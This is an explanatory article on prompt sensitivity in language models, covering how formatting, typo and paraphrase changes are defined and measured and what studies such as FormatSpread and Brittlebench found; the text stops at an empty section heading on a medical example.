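# Sensitivity of language model answers to surface formatting and prompt presentation

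## What counts as a surface change, and how sensitivity to it is measured

A large language model is a program that replies to a text, called the prompt, by continuing it. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or test scores vary when the form of the prompt changes but the request stays the same. The three layouts below present the same question.

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
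(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - Which planet is closest to the Sun?
I. Venus
II. Mercury
ANSWER -
```

```
question::: Which planet is closest to the Sun? || [1] Venus || [2] Mercury || answer:::
```

The colons, capitals and numerals carry no information about planets. If a model picks Mercury in the first layout and Venus in the second, the layout decided the answer. Someone who types the second version gets a wrong answer and has no way of knowing that a dash and some capitals caused it. A researcher who tests the model in only one layout gets a score that reflects both what the model has learned about the solar system and how well that layout suits it, and the balance between the two may differ from model to model.

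### Prompts and training

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, stretches of white space) and replaces each with a number. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be drawn. "Answer:" and "ANSWER -" are different token sequences, so the model's computations differ from the start. Nothing in the network's design guarantees that they produce the same output, and when they do, it is a result of training.

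A prompt template is the fixed text and layout that each question goes into. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a string with placeholders and notes that the large benchmarks of the time used a single template per task for every model. Many tests use few-shot prompts, which put worked examples before the question; zero-shot prompts have none. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) builds its few-shot prompts by joining an instruction, solved examples and the new question with its answer field left empty, all in the same format. A formatting choice therefore appears six times in a five-shot prompt.

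A base model has learned only to predict the next token, so it may follow a bare question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Instruction tuning continues the training on instructions paired with good responses, which teaches the model to carry out requests. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, find it counterintuitive that tuned models should still depend much on a prompt template, because instruction-tuning datasets phrase their tasks in many different ways.

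Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows instruction tuning. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a score that predicts people's preference. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. The chat and instruct models that companies release, called "aligned models" here, have normally gone through instruction tuning and RLHF or a similar method.

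### Kinds of surface change

The smallest changes concern separators and casing. Sclar and colleagues describe a prompt format as a series of fields, each made of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Their tool FormatSpread swaps the separator for a dash, a tab, a line break or a run of colons, changes what comes between the fields, and sets the descriptors in capitals, lower case or title case. Sclar and colleagues took these options from formats that people write. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) pads the beginning and end of the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks.

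Multiple-choice questions allow changes to the labels and the order of the options. Letters can become Arabic or Roman numerals, and "(A)" can become "A." or "[A]". Reordering is a slightly larger change, because it moves the correct answer from one label to another. A study of order therefore has to compare the content of the chosen options rather than their labels. If "Mercury" is option B in one version and option A in the other, a model that picks Mercury both times has given the same answer.

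Researchers can add typos in controlled amounts. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) alters one, two, four or eight tokens of a question by inserting a letter, omitting one, swapping two neighbouring letters, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It uses five random seeds for each number of tokens, which gives 20 misspelled versions of every question. The default in Brittlebench (Romanou and colleagues) is much rougher and gives each word a 50% chance of receiving typos. The benchmark also splits words, merges them and deletes function words such as "of". These changes differ somewhat from swapping a separator, because a reader has to repair a garbled sentence before answering it, and a lower score may only mean that the repair sometimes failed.

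A paraphrase changes the wording itself, through synonyms, a different sentence structure or free rewriting. Researchers now mostly use language models to write paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword an existing instruction, to describe the task and then write new instructions for it, or to do the describing and writing in separate steps. They obtained more than 175 usable paraphrases per task on average.

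Brittlebench also includes a group of changes that Romanou and colleagues call prompt augmentation, which add a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal, or an explanation. These additions don't change the correct answer, but a persona is new content and fits the definition of a surface change only loosely. A drop in accuracy after adding a persona would therefore be a different finding from a drop after adding a line break.

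### Deciding that two prompts ask the same thing

Every measurement of prompt sensitivity assumes that the prompts being compared are equivalent. If they are not, a model may be right to change its answer, because the question has changed. Researchers have supported this assumption in several ways.

FormatSpread ensures equivalence through the way it builds formats. Its grammar has a handful of rules for building a format out of fields and lists. Two formats count as equivalent if the same rules produced them, their descriptors use the same words, and their parts are also equivalent. Equivalent formats can therefore differ in separators, spacing, casing and numbering style, but not in wording. The three layouts of the planet question pass this test. Sclar and colleagues added two safeguards. When the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match, so no prompt asks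 for "A or B" above a list numbered I and II. Further rules exclude combinations that nobody would write, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields themselves share a line. This guarantee of equivalence is about as strong as possible, but it covers only layout.

Romanou and colleagues define a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They checked the four kinds of damage most likely to violate this definition: typos, deleted function words, merged words, and split words. For each combination of benchmark and kind of damage, three experts labeled 35 samples. GPT-5 judged 100 samples per combination, 2,400 in all, and found five failures. In the failed cases, the damage had affected a phrase like "greater than", a piece of mathematical notation, or a small word that linked two quantities. The experts and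 GPT-5 agreed on 94% of the samples they both judged. The test is clear and easy to apply, but it requires questions with known answers, and it passes badly garbled questions as long as somebody could still work out what they say.

Open requests have no answer key, so Chatterjee and colleagues call prompts "intent-aligned" if they are designed to elicit responses based on the same underlying goal, intent or meaning. This definition covers requests for poems as well as exam questions. However, it makes equivalence depend on what the prompt writer intended, and it gives no way to check whether the writer succeeded.

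Using models to check the paraphrases can fill part of that gap. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses questions about which of two problems to deal with first, which have no agreed answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, with instructions to keep the objects, the numbers, the order of the options and the other facts of the case. Two other models then independently judged whether each pair had the same meaning and task constraints, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had changed substantially. After this check, 262 prompts remained. The researchers read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no edit that changed the meaning.

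### Why paraphrase is the disputed case

Swapping a separator rarely raises doubt about whether the meaning has changed, though *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) notes that small punctuation changes can alter the function of a very short utterance. With paraphrases, the question comes up constantly. The paper gives the textbook definition of a paraphrase as two units of language that carry the same meaning in different words or structures, which is hard to satisfy. Some words are synonyms only in some contexts, and listeners can infer different things from sentences that seem equivalent.

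Hand checks of machine-made paraphrases support this. Mizrahi and colleagues checked about 5,000 and rejected 10% of those for one benchmark and about 16% for another. On the second benchmark, two annotators gave the same verdict on 92% of the instructions that were checked twice, but most instructions were acceptable, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.49.

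In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) study models that grade the output of other models. One of their grading instructions asks whether a reply is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal notice can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a grader that says yes to the first question and no to the second has arguably read both correctly. People who compared pairs of these instructions rated them 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task, which is high but short of identical. Human graders' scores also shifted with the wording. Subasic and colleagues use this human variation as one baseline and measure how far the models exceed it. That seems the fairest way to treat paraphrase, because it counts against the model only the instability that the rewording does not cause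 in people.

Automatic similarity scores are less helpful. The same instructions averaged 0.93 on a common measure of sentence similarity, where 0.80 is the usual threshold for "highly similar", but the pairs that scored higher did not produce more consistent grades. Romanou and colleagues also worry that a model asked to paraphrase a question may put it into more standard language and make it easier. Model-written paraphrases could then make other models look more robust than they would with real users' phrasings.

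Some prompts do not clearly specify a task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a style of test prompt, inherited from the 2020 GPT-3 paper, that gives the text to classify with no instruction or list of permitted labels. A model given only a film review may reasonably write more of the review, and two layouts of the prompt can suggest different continuations, neither of them wrong. On multiple-choice questions, where the options at least hint at the task, accuracy varied by 20–30% across ten minimal prompts and by 2–3% across ten that spelled out the task. Vague prompts therefore explain part of the sensitivity reported in earlier work, but Pecher and colleagues do not think they explain all of it, since some variation remained under full instructions, especially in base models.

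The dispute over whether paraphrasing counts as a surface change matters much less for questions with one correct answer. For example, Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun however the question is worded. The dispute remains open for grading, advice and questions of opinion, where the choice between two near-synonyms can legitimately affect the answer.

### Measures that compare total scores

The simplest measure is spread. Write $A(p)$ for a model's accuracy on a test under template $p$. Over a set of equivalent templates $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

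$$\text{spread} = \max_i A(p_i) - \min_i A(p_i).$$

A model that scores 70%, 80% and 90% under three templates has a spread of 20 points. Sclar and colleagues, who introduced the measure in this form, recommend reporting the full range from worst to best instead of a single score. The spread depends only on the two most extreme templates, so testing more templates can increase it but never reduce it, and the spread over ten sampled formats is a lower bound on the spread over all formats. Running every format on every question would take too much compute, so FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats. To find the best, it repeatedly draws a plausible accuracy for each format based on the results so far, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates its estimate for that format. It uses half of its evaluations for this search and the other half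 to find the worst format.

Hua and colleagues prefer the standard deviation across templates,

$$\text{std} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(A(p_i) - \bar A\right)^2},$$

where $\bar A$ is the mean accuracy over the templates. In the example it is about 8 points. One freak template moves it less than it moves the spread, which is an advantage for describing typical behaviour and a drawback for anyone worried about the worst case. Mizrahi and colleagues use a relative of it, which they call divergence: how many standard deviations a benchmark's original template lies from the model's average over all paraphrases. A large value means that the published score was a lucky or unlucky draw.

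Often the purpose of a test is to find out which model is better, and then the order of the models matters more than the scores. With $K$ models ranked under two templates, and $d_k$ the difference between the two ranks of model $k$, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. If four models keep their places except that the top two change over, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Hua and colleagues average $\rho$ over all pairs of templates. Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's $W$, which takes all $m$ templates at once. Add up the ranks that each model receives, and let $S$ be the total of the squared distances of these sums from their mean. With $n$ models $S$ can be at most $S_{\max} = m^2(n^3-n)/12$, and $W$ is the fraction of that maximum which the rankings reach:

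$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}.$$

$W$ is 1 if all templates agree, because the sums are then as far apart as possible, and close to 0 if the rankings cancel out, because the sums are then nearly equal. To compare two templates, they count the pairs of models that the templates rank in the same order ($P$) and in opposite orders ($Q$), and compute Kendall's $\tau_b = (P-Q)/\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}$, where $T$ and $U$ are the numbers of ties in each ranking. The weakness of rank measures is that a slight disturbance can swap two models half a point apart, while a template that lowers every model's score by 20 points leaves the ranking unchanged.

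### Measures that follow single questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that average accuracy stays fairly steady under paraphrase while many individual predictions change, which it calls an "illusion of stability". Suppose a model answers four questions in two formats. It gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right in format A, and questions 2, 3 and 4 right in format B. Its accuracy is 75% in both formats, even though its results on questions 1 and 4 differ.

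| Question | Format A | Format B | Mean | Variance between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 (average) |

Both formats score 75%, so the spread and standard deviation are both 0. Yet the answers to half of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

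Romanou and colleagues capture this by splitting the variance of correctness in two. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}.$$

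The item part measures how much the model's accuracy differs between questions, averaged over the formats. The prompt part measures how much correctness varies within a question as the format changes. In the example, six of the eight answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The question means are 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Each is 0.25 from the overall mean of 0.75, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the average of the last column, 0.125, which is two thirds of the total. If the model had answered only questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly under both formats, the total would still be 0.1875 and the spread still 0, but the prompt part would be 0.

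Brittlebench sums the prompt part and the total variance over all benchmarks for a model, or over all models for a benchmark, and reports the first sum as a share of the second. This share can be high for a very good model even when few of its answers change. If a model answers 100 questions in two formats and misses one different question in each, only two questions flip. The total variance is 0.0099 and the prompt part is 0.005, so the share is 51%, not far below the 67% in the small example where half of the questions flipped. A high share means that the variation comes largely from the prompt, but readers have to look up the amount of variation separately.

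Other measures count more directly. Hua and colleagues give the percentage of questions on which all 12 of their templates lead to the same verdict, right or wrong. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) proposes paraphrastic consistency, the probability that a model's prediction for a problem stays the same from one phrasing to another, as a companion to accuracy. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, use the variation ratio. From an original input and $n$ altered versions of it they take the most common answer, count its occurrences $f_m$, and compute

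$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}.$$

If a model answers "B" to seven of nine versions of a question, $s$ is 2/9. Calculating $s$ requires no answer key, so it also measures stability when the answers are wrong. Measures based on correctness cannot distinguish a model that repeats the same wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time, because both score zero on every version.

POSIX, the index of Chatterjee and colleagues, goes below the answers to the probabilities. Take $N$ intent-aligned prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$, with a length of $L_j$ tokens. For two different prompts $x_i$ and $x_j$, let

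$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log \mathbb{P}(y_j\mid x_i) - \log \mathbb{P}(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}.$$

The sensitivity of the model on this set is the mean of these terms over all ordered pairs of prompts,

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij},$$

and POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the prompt sets in a test. To compute one term, take the response the model gave to one prompt, swap that prompt for an equivalent one, and see by what factor the probability of the response changes. The logarithm with its absolute value treats a doubling and a halving alike. Dividing by the length keeps long responses from dominating, since their probabilities are products of many factors. Suppose two prompts both yield the one-token answer "B", with probability 0.8 after the first and 0.4 after the second. Both terms equal the natural logarithm of 2, and $\psi$ is 0.69, although the answer never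 changed.

The index can rise even when the answer stays the same, which is useful for some purposes but not others. A halved probability is an early sign that a slightly larger change would flip the answer, and counting changed answers would miss it. But the person typing the question sees "B" both times. Chatterjee and colleagues also acknowledge that the index can rise when two responses express the same meaning in different words. Computing it requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompt versions.

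### Repeated runs as a baseline

All of these measures can register change where the format had no effect, because under sampling a model may give different answers to the same prompt. If a model gets a question right half of the time in any layout and is asked it once in each of two layouts, the two answers will differ in correctness in half of such trials. The formula above attributes all of that difference to the prompt. Random variation also inflates spread. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, ten runs of the same template will on average show a spread of about three points.

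Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, names this source of variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others. Wang finds that when two models meet on the same questions, prediction noise is typically the larger of the two. For prompt sensitivity the remedy is a third term. With $R$ for the run, Romanou and colleagues write

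$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big].$$

The middle term is now the effect of the prompt after averaging over runs, and the last term is the variation between runs of an identical prompt. Estimating them separately requires at least two runs of each question in each format. Brittlebench has only one, so Romanou and colleagues present their estimate of the prompt component as an upper bound.

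Many researchers decode greedily or at a temperature near zero, which removes most of the sampling noise. Lu and colleagues measured higher sensitivity when they sampled from the most probable tokens than when they decoded greedily, with the same models and prompts. Subasic and colleagues ran fixed prompts five times over 100 samples for each model and computed Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected agreement score for more than two raters, treating each run as a rater. Kappa was 0.89 near temperature zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

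Agreement between identical prompts was 0.89 rather than perfect because of rounding in the hardware. Models that reason at length before they answer vary even at a low temperature. Subasic and colleagues observe that these models introduce randomness that the temperature setting does not control, so fixing the temperature does not make them comparable to models that give a score directly. To measure the effect of a format change on these reasoning models, a researcher has to run the unchanged prompt several times as well.

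## Experiments that reformat questions with known answers

The most direct way to test whether presentation matters is to change the format of questions with known answers and score the model again. Most of the commonly quoted figures on prompt sensitivity come from such experiments. The best known is still FormatSpread, from 2023, although the models it tested are now several generations old.

### Early results

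Sclar and colleagues took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice tasks and 34 were text classification tasks. For each task, they drew ten equivalent formats at random, kept the worked examples and their order fixed, and used the FormatSpread search to find the best and worst of the ten.

The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every setting that used Meta's open LLaMA-2 models. The largest spread, 76 points, came from the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters. That is about ten times the median, though people often cite it as if it were typical. For GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. GPT-3.5 was probably somewhat steadier than the open models, since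 its median was lower despite the wider search.

Spreads of this size can change which model comes out ahead. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. When one model beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one format could have reported a significant advantage for either model. Choosing a "good" format would not have prevented this, because the formats that suited one model often did not suit the other.

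Sclar and colleagues used few-shot prompts, mostly with base models, and counted the most probable of the permitted answers as the model's answer. Later critics blame that kind of scoring for part of the spread. But the spreads were even larger when Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer.

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) made bigger changes to the layout in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* They wrote the same persona, instructions, examples and request in plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), and YAML and JSON (two notations programs use to store data). The table gives the gap, in points, between the best and worst layouts for three of the OpenAI models they tested.

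| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (32k) | GPT-4 Turbo preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 9.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 19.6 | 54.3 | 3.7 |
| Names in financial texts | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Translating Java to C# | 11.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Translating C# to Java | 8.7 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval-X (code translation) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| FIND (describing a function in code) | 10.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

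In the detailed results, GPT-3.5's code translation scores differ by 7 to 12 points between formats, at most 18% of the lower score, although the abstract reports variation of up to 40%. The abstract's claim that GPT-4 is more robust holds for most of the other tests, but on code translation the Turbo preview varied more than GPT-3.5 in two cases out of three, and the 32k version of GPT-4 fell from 76% to 22% on HumanEval when the prompt was in JSON.

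The best layout on MMLU depended on the model. GPT-3.5 did best with JSON and worst with Markdown, and the reverse was true for both versions of GPT-4. As a result, the GPT-4 Turbo preview led GPT-3.5 by 14 points with JSON and by 31 points with Markdown.

He and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under Markdown and JSON to only 16% of the MMLU questions. This figure is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. A model that gets 50% right in one layout and 60% in the other would give the same correct answer to 30% of the questions even if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated. The comparison probably counted replies as different when only their wording differed.

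According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

### Brittlebench

By 2025 there was reason to suspect that newer models no longer had this problem. Romanou and colleagues, a group led from Meta, tested this in Brittlebench, whose current version dates from October 2026. They ran GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They used each test in its original form and in 15 altered forms. Six of the changes damage the text: the typos, deletions, merges and splits described earlier, spaces around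 punctuation, and runs of spaces at random points. Three pad the prompt, three add material such as a persona, and three reword the question by swapping synonyms, changing the syntax or paraphrasing freely.

Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the original to each group's most harmful change, averaged over the six tests. The last column averages the four groups. All figures are in percentage points and come from prompts without worked examples.

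| Model | Original score | Damaged words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
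| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

These numbers are for the worst change in each group, so they are higher than the loss from a typical change. Averaged over all 15 changes, Claude loses about 1.5 points and GPT-5 about 4.1.

As a group, the changes that damage words lower every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and they have the largest effect of any group on both commercial models. But the group mixes very different changes. Adding spaces around punctuation, which is the closest to pure formatting, lowers the score by a quarter of a point or less in six of the eight models. Claude's score fell most with random runs of spaces, which are inserted after about one character in ten and split most longer words. A person would also read that text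 slowly. The padding and the punctuation spaces are better tests of layout alone, and they lower Claude's score by at most 1.9 points.

Padding affected the commercial models differently from the open-weight ones. In three of the six open-weight models, it reduced accuracy more than any corruption of the words did, usually because of the quotation marks. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43% to 22%, or from 33% to 11% when the prompt included worked examples. Most of these tests offer four or five options, so guessing would score over 20%. A score of 11% therefore suggests that many replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, which is a different failure from choosing the wrong option.

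Paraphrasing the questions barely lowered scores for seven of the eight models, and both Llama 3.1 models gained two to three points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier.

GPT-5 is the exception, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points on all three kinds of paraphrase. It also lost 3.7 points to spaces around punctuation, 3.8 to merged words, 3.6 to split words, 4.0 to a persona and 4.1 to an emotional appeal, but almost nothing to padding. These changes have little in common, so it would be odd if they were all about equally confusing. A difference between batches of runs could produce the same pattern. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

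The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude is also uncertain because the averages depend on the choice of tests. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests, the 95% interval for damaged words ran from 4 to 10 points for Claude and from 4 to 17 for GPT-5. The two models also ran under different conditions. The prompt required a letter inside an answer tag and allowed reasoning before it, but GPT-5 ran with its internal reasoning set to the minimum. Large evaluations often use that setting because it is cheap, but few people would choose it for a hard question.

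Combining changes lowers scores further. On MMLU, some pairs reduced Qwen3 8B's score by about 45 points, and the result depended on which change came first.

Romanou and colleagues also tried two tests that require longer answers. On HumanEval, damaged words took Llama 3.3 70B from 48% to 2% and Qwen3 32B from 37% to 1%. The models had copied the damage into their programs, producing invalid lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. Continuing a broken program in the same broken style is a fair reading of the request, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the models understood the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, padding cut Qwen3 32B from 65% to 20%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost less than five points and gained twelve when the prompt had extra material. Romanou and colleagues take the Qwen result as a sign of unstable reasoning, but the scores would also fall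 if the model gave correct answers in a form that the marking program did not expect.

### Rankings and variance

In 63% of cases, a single change altered the order of the six open-weight models on a test, with commercial models excluded. This figure counts even the smallest change in order, so the rank correlations are more informative. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94, two separate swaps give 0.89 and three give 0.83. On prompts without worked examples, most of the changes in Brittlebench produced average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, equivalent to roughly one to four such swaps. Line breaks and quotation marks were more disruptive, at 0.63 and 0.67, about what one model dropping three places would produce. With worked examples, most correlations rose above 0.9, but those for line breaks and quotation marks reached only 0.74.

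The prompt accounted for around half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones, whose total variance was also lower. These shares are upper bounds because they come from single runs.

The prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, and for less on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation. In their view, the models now know about the same amount of the tested material, so they differ mainly in how well they cope with odd formatting. This is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and guessing seems at least as likely a cause there, since a model that doesn't know the answer can switch options for any reason.

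### Does size help?

The evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive is mixed, and the effect of size depends on the kind of change. Sclar and colleagues found a substantial spread in LLaMA-2 at every size up to 70 billion parameters. In Brittlebench, the average drop halves between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but in the Qwen3 family the middle model is the most sensitive of the three. Nearly all of Llama's improvement comes from smaller losses on prompts with padding or added material. When words are damaged, the larger Llama model still loses 7.1 points, compared with 9.4 for the smaller one.

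In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words, either replacing it with a neighbouring key or swapping it with the letter beside it. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70% to 52% with wrong keys and to 42% with swapped letters. Llama 3.3 70B dropped about one point with wrong keys and 13 with swaps, though it was tested on only 100 questions. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" did almost no harm to any of the smaller models, so prompt length alone does not explain the drops.

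### Reasoning and newer models

Romanou and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps before it answers, made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces. Without chain-of-thought, this damage lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With chain-of-thought, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. The 0.41-point difference is small but statistically reliable because the test used tens of thousands of questions. Chain-of-thought might help because a model that restates the question in its own words no longer relies on the damaged version alone.

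The same three changes lowered Claude's score by between 4.3 and 6.5 points in the main results. The chain-of-thought analysis appears to count every question equally, which gives most of the weight to MMLU, by far the largest of the six tests. It also leaves out questions for which the program could not find an answer in the reply. Either could explain the smaller drop in the chain-of-thought analysis.

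Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the written reasoning. The damage lowered the reasoning's quality by about two points out of 100, and answers with better reasoning were more often correct. They conclude that reasoning protects a model only as long as the damage doesn't spoil the reasoning. The data fit this conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that hard questions lead to both poor reasoning and wrong answers.

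Zhu and colleagues found that wrong keys lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a later model, more when it used reasoning. Its accuracy started at about 91% in both settings and fell by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and by 14.7 with reasoning set to high. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward instead of correcting it. The result needs replication. It rests on 100 questions from each of four tests, and if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the difference in accuracy on the damaged questions is only about twice its standard error. The effect also varied between tests, as reasoning made the loss much larger on a test of plausible story endings but halved it on a test of physical common sense.

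Some of these typos also change the question. If "15" becomes "51" in a maths problem, the model cannot tell from the text what the original number was, and it is marked wrong even if it solves the new problem correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that most failures on GSM8K involved damaged numbers. This probably explains much of the loss from swapped characters on that benchmark, which for GPT-5.4 was 15 points without reasoning and 23 with it.

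Reasoning models look very stable when the prompt changes but the wording of the question does not. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One asked for the answer, one assigned the persona of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one required only a single letter. No model's overall accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Ku also tested whether these two models' scores were equivalent across prompts, and the tests put every difference below two points.

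The high scores limit what can be concluded. A large drop would have been visible, but models may answer questions this easy correctly even with a bad prompt. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, across 12,000 open-ended requests in 11 versions each, that the higher the average quality of the responses to a request, the less the quality varied between versions. Part of that link is automatic, because scores near the top of a 100-point scale have little room to vary. Ku also switched reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their scores by about three points, but this was a separate experiment, so it remains unclear whether reasoning made them stable across prompts.

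Ku's results for smaller models show that a short test can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to prompts. On a single exam of 77 questions, a distilled 8-billion-parameter model (one trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning) scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, a statistically significant spread of 17 points. On the 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63% under the same prompts.

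In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models of late 2026, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on 136 families of four easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts in a family differ in names, clause order or visual details. The five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they got all 16 attempts (four per prompt) right for only 85.8% of families.

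That gap does not measure prompt sensitivity in the sense used here. The variants may have different correct answers, more than half of the prompts include an image, and the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model on a panel had failed. Repeated attempts at the same prompt also count towards the 16. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular prompts or families, while the models make no errors on most families.

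These results suggest that how sensitive recent frontier models are depends on the kind of change. Changes to instructions and layout now move their scores by a point or two in most of the measurements, with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning as the main exception. Damaged words still lower their scores by several points, and reasoning has not reliably prevented this drop.

### A medical example

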